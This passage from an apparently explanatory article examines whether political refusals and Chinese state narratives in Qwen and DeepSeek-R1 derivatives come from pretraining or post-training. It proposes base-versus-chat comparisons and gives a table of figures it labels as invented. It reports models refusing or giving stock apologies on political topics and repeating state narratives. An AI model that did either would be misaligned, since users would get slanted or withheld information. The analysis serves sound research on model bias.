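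The two derivatives that still refused or hedged also repeated state narratives. One called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and the other described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". Ito and Takaguchi read the answers individually and found that the other two derivatives had lost much of their political character. All four had received further pretraining on Japanese text, so that training alone cannot explain the difference.

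Knowing which version of Qwen each company started from might show where the narratives came from. Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four models, but most of the originals in their wider list of Japanese derivatives are Qwen models without "Instruct" or "Chat" in their names, the usual labels for post-trained versions. If a company started from a base model, it skipped most of Alibaba's post-training, and any state narratives must have come from Qwen's base model or the company's own training examples. If it started from an assistant, the narratives could also have come from Alibaba's post-training. The Japanese results therefore show that narratives can persist, but not where they came from.

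### Separate answers for refusals and narratives

Refusals probably come almost entirely from post-training. They evidently did in DeepSeek-R1-70B, because its starting model, Llama 3.3, did not share them. Training on scripted news has a different effect, and led Llama 2 to argue the government's case. Gaps in the pretraining data might make a model more likely to say it doesn't know, but they would not explain why it gives a stock apology when asked about subjects it can describe accurately in plain-text completions.

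Post-training is also the most likely source of the most formulaic narratives. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 left its reasoning section empty before both its stock positive answers and its refusals. Ordinary web text has no reasoning section, so R1 must have learned to leave it empty in post-training. The wording of the answers could still come from pretraining. Chinese state media have repeated phrases about Taiwan's status so often that R1 may have learned them in pretraining and needed post-training only to use them in its answers.

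Pretraining better explains milder slants, particularly in Chinese, because similar ones appear in American models. It might also help explain why R1-1776's Chinese answers changed so little, if R1's base model already tends to give the government's account in Chinese. Asking the base model the same questions in Chinese and English would be a simple test of this.

Testing the base and post-trained models in both formats can more systematically separate narratives that come from pretraining from those that come from post-training. The figures below are invented and give the share of answers that contain a state narrative.

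| Invented example | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 45% |
| Post-trained model | 25% | 90% |

In this example, post-training adds 45 percentage points in chat format but only 5 in plain text. A decensored variant that exactly undid the political effect of post-training would still give state narratives in 45% of its chat answers. If the variant gave them in only 5%, its makers would have changed something already in the base model, and the new account might have come from their examples.

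The 45% would be a fair baseline only if the base model had no assistant training, which is doubtful for Qwen3.5. Researchers could get a second estimate by post-training the base model on human-written examples about cooking, coding and other non-political subjects. Using another model's answers would be riskier, since Conmy's student model became much more likely to deny facts about China after training on answers that hardly mentioned China.
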